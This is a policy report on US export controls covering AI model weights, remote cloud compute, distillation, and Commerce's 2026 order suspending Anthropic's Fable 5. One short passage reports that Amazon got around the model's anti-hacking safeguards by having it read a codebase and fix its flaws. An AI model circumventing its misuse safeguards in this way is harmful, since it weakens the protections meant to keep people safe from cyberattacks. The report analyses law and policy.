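BIS also had to deal with foreign companies that trained models on rented chips in the United States. Suppose the American subsidiary of an Indian company rents 20,000 H100s in Texas. Neither the rental nor the training is an export, but sending the finished weights to India would be. The cloud provider might never learn of the transfer.

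BIS addressed the problem with "red flag 28". A red flag is a warning sign that obliges a company to ask questions before going ahead, because a company that ignores one may later be treated as having known about a violation. Red flag 28 applied when a provider rented out computing power to help train a 4E091 model for a customer, if the customer or its parent company was headquartered outside the United States and the 18 allies. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a license itself or tell the customer to get one. Otherwise, according to BIS, the provider could be aiding and abetting a violation if the weights were exported without a license.

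This linked the control on weights to the control on computing power. Together with the certificate that chip buyers in allied countries had to sign, it made cloud providers partly responsible for what their customers trained, although renting out a chip still did not count as an export.

Providers could have estimated the size of a training run from their own records. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 20,000 H100s take about five months to perform 10²⁶ operations. But a customer could have started training with one provider and finished with another, so neither saw a run above the threshold. The customer could also have promised to publish the weights, in which case it would not have needed a license. The provider would have had to rely heavily on what the customer told it.

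### Training compute as a measure of capability

BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for what a model can do. Its main evidence was that more computing power generally produces a better model for a given architecture. Compute also has a practical advantage because developers decide how much to use before training, when they cannot yet test the model's abilities.

However, developers keep improving their architectures and methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that pace continued, a developer in November 2026 could use roughly 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, far below the threshold, to match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in January 2025. BIS acknowledged that closed developers had private methods that got more capability out of the same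 compute.

About three weeks before BIS issued the rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a model trained with far less computation than the threshold could do about as well as leading American models on many tests. Its DeepSeek-V3 model used 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By BIS's formula, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. The formula also leaves out the computing power that a model uses after training, and many newer models give better answers when they calculate for longer.

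The exemption for closed models behind the best open one had the same weakness, because it compared models by training operations instead of ability. An efficiently trained closed model could have been exempt despite being better than every open model, and a wastefully trained one could have needed a license despite being worse than the best open model.

Training compute is still useful for deciding which models officials should examine first, since few developers can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. It is much less suitable as the only test of whether a model's weights may be exported. In June 2026, the government acted against two models in response to a report about what one of them could do.

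### Strong open models from China

BIS's case for the control depended on closed American models being well ahead of anything a foreign buyer could download. By late 2026 the best open-weight models came from China and were only months behind the leading closed ones, so a control on weights could at most have protected a lead of that length.

A lead of a few months can still matter. For example, if a new model finds software flaws that older ones miss, a delay gives companies time to fix them before attackers get a similar model. That is a reason to protect the newest models for a short time, and BIS's rising threshold suited that aim fairly well. But the threshold would have depended on what Chinese developers chose to publish, because each stronger open model would have exempted more closed American models from the control.

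The exemption for published weights may also have created bad incentives. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argues that it gave countries outside the allied group a reason to turn to open models, and that this could make China the leader in the field. Avoiding a license is a weak reason for a company to give away a model it earns money by keeping closed, but a developer with government funding might find publication more attractive. BIS had no good alternative for models that were already public because, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

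### Selling answers and distillation

Most customers never receive a leading model's weights. They send a question over the internet, and the developer's servers calculate an answer and send back only that. The AI Diffusion Rule did not restrict this kind of access, so a developer could have sold answers from a controlled model to customers in countries where it could not have sent the weights.

A customer can still use the answers to copy some of the model's abilities. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. The developer doesn't get the original weights and needs chips for the training, but it may save much of the effort of learning how to produce good answers.

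In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. One US official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

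If the accusations are right, Chinese companies gained some of the benefit of American weights without anyone exporting them. BIS's provision on training data would have covered some of the resulting models, because their developers would have had to add the operations used to train the American model to their own total. But a developer could have avoided the control by publishing its weights, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had all published models.

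BIS never enforced entry 4E091 and removed it in November 2026 along with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster reports. Red flag 28 depended on the entry, so it lost its purpose. The general restrictions on military uses and listed organizations can still apply to unpublished weights.

### How Commerce made Anthropic withdraw two models

Five months before BIS removed the control, the Commerce Department used its export powers directly against two models. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Amazon then found a way around some of those safeguards, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

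On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reports that he ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a license, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not check the nationality of every user, so it disabled both models for everyone.

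Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the reason for the order. According to the company, the bypass essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed the company in an open letter.

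Accounts of the hours before the order differ. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing before then about a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if the request to pause came on the same day.

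### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the government had also used to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025. Officials often use such letters to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

He cited two main powers. A regulation, § 744.22, lets Commerce require licenses when there is a risk that military intelligence services in certain countries will use an item. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second power before, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*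 (2026).

The regulation was a poor match for the order because it concerns military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, while Lutnick restricted access for every foreign national, including those from allied countries. He wrote that officials feared diversion to military intelligence users. Commerce could argue that a narrower ban would not work because accounts are easy to share across borders. But *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, notes that Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

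In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice process that the statute sets out for the emerging-technology power. They also asked whether it had tested competing models against the same standard.

### Whether using a model is an export

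The most important legal problem was that neither power applies unless something is exported. If a person in London asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on a server and only the answer crosses the border. For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce had to show that Anthropic would "release" technology or source code to them by letting them use the model. Harvard Law Review considers this argument weak because users never see the weights or the code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology does not amount to receiving it, and it had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

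Commerce could reply that distillation makes access to a model equivalent to release. The same essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. An engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, but the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. By the same logic, the risk that someone will distill a model should not make its answers a controlled release.

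Anthropic also had a possible defense in the exception for published software, since it had offered Fable 5 to the public. But this defense is hard to reconcile with its better argument, that users received only answers. If that is right, Anthropic had published access to the model rather than the model itself.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested another theory, that an individual answer from a model might be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item, such as a weapon part. That would be a more conventional use of export law, and Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that officials have largely neglected it. This theory would not easily support the June order, because Lutnick restricted the whole model, not particular answers.

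ECCN 4E091 was formally still in force in June 2026, but it would not have helped Commerce either, because BIS had explicitly excluded online access and exempted most foreign employees of American companies. On ChinaTalk, the former US official Chris McGuire pointed out that the administration had refused to enforce that control but then introduced a new one. The earlier control applied to copies of model weights, whereas the new one in effect restricts the use of two models, which Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes as an unprecedented use of export control law.

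### Licensing by letter

On June 23 the company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in a federal court in Washington. Three days later Lutnick partly lifted it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic could now provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations without a license, after promising to work with the government on standards for releasing its models. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that the permission also covered those organizations' foreign employees. Both models became available again on July 1.

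President Trump had signed an executive order on June 2 that disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's later steps nevertheless amounted to a licensing system. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 on June 26 supports that view, because the company released it only to a short list of government-approved partners. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did so without a public export order.

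In October the government had still not published its framework for such releases. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and lists basic matters that remained unclear, including which models it covered. ECCN 4E091 used a crude measure, but developers could calculate whether a model was above its threshold. Lutnick's letter gave other developers no comparable way to tell whether their next model would need a license.

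## Why renting computing power was not an export, and early attempts to regulate it

The argument that Fable 5's users received only answers goes back to a 2009 BIS letter about rented computers. A company had asked how the EAR applied to "grid" and "cloud" computing, in which a customer sends data over the internet and the provider's machines do the calculation. In its reply of January 13, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) treated this as a service outside the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit goods, software or technology to the user.

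When a foreign customer rents computing power, the machine stays where it is, and only the customer's data and results cross the border. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that because the service was outside the regulations, the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

### Limits of the 2009 opinion

BIS made one important exception, under section 744.6 of the EAR, which restricts what Americans may do as well as what they may ship. In 2009 that section required a license for any service, even one otherwise outside the EAR, that a US person knew would directly assist work on missiles in certain countries, or on chemical or biological weapons anywhere. A provider therefore needed a license if it knew that a customer was using its machines to design nerve gas. But it had no general duty to find out, and the company that wrote to BIS had said it could not see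 what its customers ran.

A provider could also become an exporter by supplying technical advice, or software or manuals that were not publicly available, along with the service. A provider whose engineers coached a Chinese customer on running a large cluster would be more likely to count as an exporter than one that only opened an account.

The opinion left some exports of calculation results with no obvious exporter. Under the EAR, an exporter has to be in the United States. A customer in Shanghai who downloads results from a server in Texas doesn't meet that requirement, and BIS said that the provider was not the exporter either unless it acted as the customer's agent. Red flag 28, in the January 2025 rule on model weights, was an attempt to make providers ask about such downloads.

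BIS already had one rule on remote use. A license exception called APP let sellers ship certain computers abroad on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not get access to them, in person or over a network. BIS could therefore restrict remote use as a condition of exporting a machine, even though remote use was not itself an export. In the opinion, BIS confirmed that such conditions still applied if the new owner used the machine to provide an unregulated service, but waived them for clouds that spread work over many machines, because nobody could tell which customer was using which one. BIS returned to this kind of condition in its 2025 plan for approved data centers and again in November 2026.

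A second letter, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), applied the same reasoning to software. It concerned online shops whose customers use a program on the provider's server without downloading it. Some of the programs contained encryption that certain foreign governments needed a license to receive. BIS answered that those governments could use the programs on a server in the United States without a license, because the software itself did not move.

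Neither letter was a regulation, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. Yet fifteen years later the software industry still cited the 2009 letter as the settled position.

### Renting a chip that you cannot buy

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Tencent agreed to rent 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips from a cloud company in Japan for $1.2 billion. Tencent would have needed a license to buy those chips, and BIS would almost certainly have refused it. The headquarters test applies wherever the company operates, so Tencent would have needed the license for a site in Osaka as well as one in Shanghai.

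But the buyer was the Japanese provider. A company headquartered in Japan could receive B200s there without a license, since BIS was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. Tencent was not a party to that sale. Nor was it an end user, which the EAR defines as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses an item, because it would not receive the chips. When its engineers later logged in from China, they would be buying a service, which was not subject to the regulations under the 2009 opinion.

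At 40 percent of their peak speed, 15,000 B200s can perform 10²⁶ operations in just under three months. The roughly 10,000 H200s that Tencent had received under license by mid-August 2026 would need nearly ten months. The lawful rental therefore provided more than three times as much training capacity as the lawful purchases, and it did not need BIS approval.

Smaller rentals could be useful too. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train systems for finance and science. Tan considers this enough to adapt a leading model, but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That may underestimate what the chips could do. On the same assumptions as before, 2,300 B200s would need less than three weeks to perform the 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations that DeepSeek-V3 required, and about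 a year and a half to perform 10²⁶.

### The request for comments in October 2023

In its October 2023 chip rule, BIS publicly raised the concern that Chinese companies could undermine the controls by using infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the industry's term for rented computing power and storage. It also asked more broadly about customers of any nationality who used such services to develop large models with dangerous capabilities.

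CSET (2024) advised against controlling what American providers sold to Chinese customers. It thought few Chinese companies were seeking controlled chips this way, and was most worried about access through data centers that Chinese cloud companies owned abroad. The new headquarters test already stopped those companies from buying the chips. There was little public evidence at the time that Chinese companies were training leading models on foreign clouds. CSET suggested that high costs and China's restrictions on sending data abroad might be among the reasons. It expected demand to grow if the chips available in China fell further behind.

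That forecast proved more reliable than the advice. A B200 has about fifteen times the total processing performance of the H20, so by 2025 Chinese companies had a much stronger reason to rent abroad. They also turned to data centers owned by other companies, which the headquarters test did not cover. The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, estimated that about 13 percent of China's remote access to American AI chips came from data centers in the United States (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). ByteDance accounted for most of that share, and the group expected it to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips from American providers by the end of 2026.

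The second figure is very uncertain, since the group gave a range of 10,000 to 200,000. Some of those chips may have served TikTok's American business, in which ByteDance kept a 19.9 percent stake, rather than ByteDance's AI laboratory. Even at the bottom of the range, ByteDance was renting thousands of chips that it could not have bought.

CSET had also expected Chinese organizations in defense work to avoid foreign clouds for fear of spying. Tan counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought access to restricted American technology through the cloud. State-linked entities are not necessarily military, so the count weakens CSET's expectation but does not refute it.

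CSET's best argument was that foreign competitors could avoid the rules. It reasoned that BIS could regulate cloud services only through § 744.6, which binds US citizens and permanent residents, American companies and people in the United States. A foreign provider could therefore avoid regulation by taking Americans off its China sales team. Foreign companies already owned large clusters. Yotta, an Indian company, had ordered 16,000 H100s for delivery by July 2024 and planned to order as many again. American providers would have lost Chinese customers to foreign competitors.

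The Tencent deal supports this, because a ban on American providers would not have affected it. But BIS could have influenced the Japanese provider through the American chips it needed. Tan points out that BIS had the authority to put conditions on the export of those chips. The APP exception had done so for ordinary computers before 2009. For Japan, BIS would first have had to introduce a license requirement for the chips, which would have caused some diplomatic friction. CSET's analysis understated how much influence BIS could have over foreign providers.

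The comment also warned that a ban would push Chinese developers toward domestic chips. That was a real drawback, but the Chinese government was soon pushing them that way too. CSET's remaining argument was that the United States could learn something about Chinese companies' progress if they used American clouds, especially if providers had to report how much computing power those customers used.

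The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which represents more than 400 companies, gave BIS a different account in its *Comment of the Software & Information Industry Association to interim final rule* (2024). It said that providers generally cannot see what their customers are doing, because customer content is encrypted and customers treat their training methods as trade secrets. SIIA argued that requiring providers to describe a customer's model would therefore produce little information and drive customers to foreign competitors.

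If the industry was right, the US could learn much less about Chinese AI from American clouds than CSET hoped. Tan, taking a position between the two, writes that providers generally say they do not monitor workloads but are technically able to, and that US surveillance law lets the government collect information from them about foreigners abroad. Even without reading any data, a provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long. That is enough to spot a very large training run, though not to find out what the model is for.

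SIIA also asked BIS to publish a complete list of restricted customers and to treat American and foreign providers equally. BIS did not follow the second suggestion in November 2026, when it applied the new restrictions to foreign data centers but not to those in the United States. The industry had feared rules that would favor its foreign rivals, but in this respect the restrictions put those rivals at a disadvantage.

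SIIA also complained that cloud controls would duplicate an October 2023 presidential order on AI. Twelve days after SIIA's comment, BIS published its proposal for carrying out that order.

### Identifying foreign customers under emergency powers

BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), proposed on January 29, was not an export control. It relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President regulate dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. The emergency in this case concerned foreign hackers. Because the law covers transactions as well as goods, BIS did not need to show that the provider had exported anything.

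The original aim had little to do with training AI. Hackers rented American servers for an attack, abandoned them and rented others, often through foreign resellers that kept poor records. In January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign cloud customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added reports on large AI training runs. BIS combined the two in one proposal with these main duties:

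- American providers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records about them.
- They would have to make their foreign resellers do the same.
- They would have to report to the Commerce Department if they knew that a transaction could allow a foreign customer to train a large model with capabilities useful for hacking. Resellers would report through them.
- The Commerce Department could order them to restrict or close accounts linked to hackers, or to countries from which many hackers operated.

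A provider could apply for an exemption from the identity checks if it followed approved security practices. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) compares the checks to those other industries already make to detect fraud and terrorist financing. But when BIS first asked about identity checks in 2021, commenters told it that cloud providers usually collected an email address and a payment method, and had no uniform practice beyond that. Some also predicted that skilled hackers would get around any check.

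BIS left the exact definition of a reportable model for later. Until the Commerce Department settled it, Executive Order 14110 supplied a temporary one. The model had to take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, on a cluster in a single data center that could perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so:

10²⁰ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁵) = 50,000 H100s

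A customer with 40,000 H100s could have finished a run of 10²⁶ operations in about ten weeks without triggering a report, because the cluster was too small to meet the definition. If BIS had kept this definition, it would have received reports on only the very largest customers.

The proposal was also poorly suited to limiting Chinese access to chips. It applied to foreign customers from every country, so British and Chinese laboratories would have had the same duties to identify themselves. But it covered only American providers and their resellers, which left out a Japanese company renting out its own B200s. Reporting a training run would not have stopped it. The Commerce Department could have restricted an account over hacking, but the proposal gave it no general authority to deny computing power to a Chinese company that might help China's military.

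The proposal was more promising as a source of information. In 2024 nobody outside the cloud companies knew how much computing power Chinese developers rented in the United States, and two years later the government still had to rely on informal knowledge. Regular reports would have helped show whether these rentals were as rare as CSET thought.

The comment period ended on April 29, 2024, but BIS did not issue a final rule. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, which removed the basis for the training reports. He left his own 2021 order in place, so BIS could still have gone ahead with the identity checks, but it had not done so by June 2026. That month, *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that providers had no binding obligation to verify their customers or share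 information about them with the government.

Some members of Congress were by then willing to accept a weaker measure. IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) describes a bill by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, that would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

### The warning of May 2025

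On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and published a policy statement about chips used to train AI models. BIS warned that training a model for a company headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau could require a license if those involved knew that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

The statement relied on existing "catch-all" controls, which apply to otherwise unrestricted dealings if the people involved know of a forbidden purpose. BIS described three situations in which they might apply:

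1. A seller ships advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them for such training.
2. A foreign provider that already has the chips starts using them for such training.
3. An American person or company supports such training in any way, for example by renting out the chips.

The third situation comes under § 744.6, which BIS had also cited in 2009. BIS had since widened the section to cover military intelligence in China and several other countries, and "support" now included services that a US person knew might assist or benefit the forbidden purpose, even indirectly. BIS could therefore require a license for a cloud service without calling it an export.

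In the second situation, BIS relied on the rule that a change of end use abroad counts as an in-country transfer. A data center in Malaysia might buy chips to serve local banks and later use them to train a model for Chinese military intelligence. The chips would stay in the same rack, but BIS could treat the new use as a transfer that needed a license. This went beyond the 2009 opinion, which had considered only whether the provider sent anything to the customer. The reasoning does not apply to a data center in Texas, because an in-country transfer has to take place abroad.

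All three situations require both knowledge and a narrow kind of purpose. Suppose Tencent trains a general language model on its rented B200s in Japan to use in its own apps. The provider has no reason to think the customer is a military intelligence service, so it needs no license. Tencent might later sell a version of the model to such a service, but by then the training would be over. The catch-all would apply more clearly if the service itself ordered the model through a front company and the provider had strong reason to suspect it.

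The statement discouraged providers from ignoring obvious signs, because the EAR counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge. It did not restrict ordinary commercial training, and Tencent made its Japanese deal seven months later. Tan wrote in May 2026 that neither the Biden nor the Trump administration had issued specific, enforceable license requirements for remote use, and suggested that both saw some strategic value in not imposing them.

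### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress tried to give BIS authority over remote access itself, a more direct solution. The House passed a first version of the Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a new version in April 2025.

The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, would add remote access to the Export Control Reform Act alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It defines remote access as access by a foreign person, over a network, to an item under US jurisdiction that is physically somewhere else. The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Penalties would apply to those who provide unlawful access as well as those who use it.

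Under the bill, no one would need a license until BIS wrote a rule requiring one. The Commerce Department would have to keep two congressional committees informed about the risk, the method and the likely economic effect, but the committees could not veto the rule.

During the House debate, some supporters described the bill as narrower or stronger than it was. Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, said it defined remote access as access by people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The text refers to any "foreign person", so BIS could also use it against a company in France or India. Gabe Amo, who led the debate for the Democrats, said the bill "demands" action from the administration, but its main provisions only allow such action.

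This table shows how each approach would apply if Tencent rented chips for ordinary commercial training, with no known link to weapons or military intelligence.

| Approach | Japanese provider with chips in Osaka | American provider with chips in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 opinion | No license | No license |
| January 2024 proposal, never final | Not covered | Identity check, and a report if the run is large enough |
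| May 2025 statement | No license | No license |
| Remote Access Security Act | License if BIS writes a rule requiring one | License if BIS writes a rule requiring one |

The Act is the only one of these that could restrict both rentals. A rule for foreign data centers alone gives Chinese companies a reason to rent in the United States instead, as Tan warned six months before BIS adopted such a rule. Even with the Act in force, the 2018 Act treats a company organized under American law as a US person, so BIS might not be able to stop ByteDance's American subsidiary from training a model with staff in California, though it could stop engineers in Beijing from logging in to the same chips.

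Supporters in the House argued for the bill on grounds of consistency. Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, said "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, partly agreed, telling the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and having them. But Rogelberg also quotes him calling remote access "a feature of the last policy" rather than a loophole.

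Renting a chip differs from owning one in ways that matter to the choice of control. A provider can cut off a customer who rents, but BIS can hardly recover a chip from Shanghai. A rented chip in Osaka also can't guide a weapon that has to work without a network connection. For training a model, however, renting gives the customer nearly everything that ownership would, and the customer can take the finished weights home.

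Tan gives three objections to acting too early. The United States can cut off cloud access only once, so it might be better to hold the threat in reserve. China might retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it restricted rare earth exports after Washington extended export controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies. Foreign data centers might also choose Chinese chips to avoid the cost of checking their customers. The first objection applies more to a ban than to the bill, because BIS needs clear legal authority before it can credibly threaten to restrict cloud services in the United States. The third was weak while China was short of AI chips for its own use, but would become stronger if Chinese production grew.

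Staffing was a more immediate problem. BIS was already struggling to check physical exports, and Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026) notes that the bill authorizes no new funding. If BIS used the new authority widely, it would depend on cloud companies to do much of the checking.

Despite these objections, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 51 to 0, and the full House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, with 39 members not voting. All 22 opponents were Republicans. The Senate referred the bill to its Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and did not vote on it in the following months.

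The idea returned in December as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, the chair of the Banking Committee, agreed on December 3 to attach three chip bills to the defense bill. The chip bills included language on remote access backed by Senator David McCormick, who had introduced the Senate version of Lawler's bill a year earlier.

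House Republicans released the text of the defense bill on December 8. Chris McGuire, quoted in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), said it would make the Commerce Department require a license for remote use of AI chips. That goes further than Lawler's bill, which leaves the decision to the department. The House could vote on the defense bill as soon as that week, but as of December 9 the separate Remote Access Security Act had not become law.

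## The license requirement for data centers that serve Chinese companies

On November 19, 2026, without waiting for Congress to give it authority over remote access, BIS added § 744.24 to the EAR. The section requires a license to export or transfer advanced AI chips to a data center abroad if that data center will supply a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Renting out the chips is still not an export in itself, so BIS can restrict a rental only where it can identify a shipment or transfer of the chips.

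### Which chips, which sellers and which customers

Suppose a supplier in Taiwan has an order for 1,000 H100s from a data center operator in Osaka. The supplier first has to check whether § 744.24 covers the product. According to Morrison Foerster, the section covers everything in ECCN 3A090 except separately sold high-bandwidth memory. It also covers the computers in 4A090, products in other entries that contain comparable chips, and associated software and technology. The H100 is therefore covered, as are the weaker data center chips in 3A090.b. The H20 is outside 3A090, so a shipment of H20s to the same operator would not need a license under this section.

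The supplier needs a license only if it has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that the operator will use the chips in the restricted kind of data center. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. A supplier that has seen loan documents naming Tencent as the operator's main customer can hardly claim that it did not know. If the operator unexpectedly signs Tencent six months after delivery, the supplier has not violated the requirement, though the operator may now need a license.

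The restricted customers are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under US arms embargo. This is the 2023 headquarters test, which BIS now applies to the data center's customers as well as to the parties to the sale. The license requirement covers both direct and indirect access, so it still applies if the Osaka operator rents to a Singaporean reseller that then rents to Tencent.

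BIS also expects data centers and exporters to look into any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in those places, which is a wider inquiry than the test itself. A Chinese fund that owns 30 percent of a Singaporean start-up is not its ultimate parent, but a provider would have to find out about the fund to be sure of that.

Under § 744.24, according to Morrison Foerster, American chips remain controlled even as part of a foreign product. The usual allowance for foreign products with little American content does not apply. Under that allowance, a $10 million data center module made in Japan would be outside the EAR if it contained $2 million of controlled American parts, because 20 percent is below the general limit of 25 percent.

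### The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP

BIS counts computing power as "significant" when it exceeds 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), added up over the chips. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 H100s

A data center stays below the threshold if it provides Chinese companies with no more than 757 H100s. The table gives the equivalent limits for other Nvidia products, using approximate TPPs for the newer ones.

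| Chip | TPP | Number that reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | about 333 |
| Blackwell chip in a 72-chip rack | 40,000 | about 300, or just over four racks |
| Blackwell Ultra chip in a 72-chip rack | 60,000 | about 200, or just under three racks |

Blackwell Ultra scores so high because it is especially fast with 4-bit numbers, and TPP is based on the number format that gives a chip its highest score. Developers mostly train models with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, so a customer who rents these chips reaches the threshold with less capacity that is useful for training.

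The threshold is a small amount of hardware by industry standards, less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a small buyer import each year without a license. Tencent's 15,000 rented B200s in Japan are 45 times the threshold, and the 2,300 Blackwell chips that INF Tech was using in Indonesia are about seven times.

The threshold is also small compared with the power demand of an average Malaysian data center. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia has 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, an average of about 200 megawatts each. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so the 758 H100s needed to reach the threshold draw roughly one megawatt. A Chinese customer could therefore put an average Malaysian site over the threshold by using about half a percent of its power.

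### What a cluster at the threshold can do

To convert TPP into training speed, one divides by the bit length. For 16-bit numbers:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷, operations per second

At 40 percent of peak speed, the cluster performs 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 2.3 × 10²⁴ in 90 days. That is seven times the training compute that OpenAI reported for GPT-3 in 2020, about 70 percent of the total for DeepSeek-V3, and 6 percent of what Meta reported for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024.

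| Training run | Operations | Time on a cluster at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 12 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | about four months |
| Llama 3.1, largest version (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | about four years |
| The former threshold for controlled model weights | 10²⁶ | more than ten years |

BIS wants to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models on foreign clouds. The threshold is clearly low enough to do this for models trained from scratch with 10²⁶ operations or more, but it is less restrictive for a developer that uses its chips efficiently. DeepSeek did much of its training with 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles the speed and would cut the four months to two. Training methods have also improved since 2024. If the compute needed for a given level of performance has kept halving every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer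 in November 2026 could match DeepSeek-V3 on this cluster in less than three weeks.

BIS also mentions running models, for which the permitted amount is more generous. By a simple estimate, an H100 running a model with 70 billion one-byte weights can serve up to about 295 users at once, so 757 H100s could serve more than 200,000. The real number would be lower because each conversation also uses memory, but still enough for a substantial commercial service.

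TPP measures computing speed, so the threshold ignores how long a customer rents the chips. A company that rents 800 H100s for a day is above the threshold, while one that rents 700 for three years is below it, even though the second could do almost a thousand times as much computing. This helps regulators because a provider can work out in advance whether a contract is too large. But it makes the threshold a poor guide to how much training a customer will eventually do.

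### Linked data centers

BIS adds up the chips in "linked data centers", so a provider can't stay below the threshold by splitting 3,000 H100s among four linked buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The buildings don't have to be close together, since a digital link is enough.

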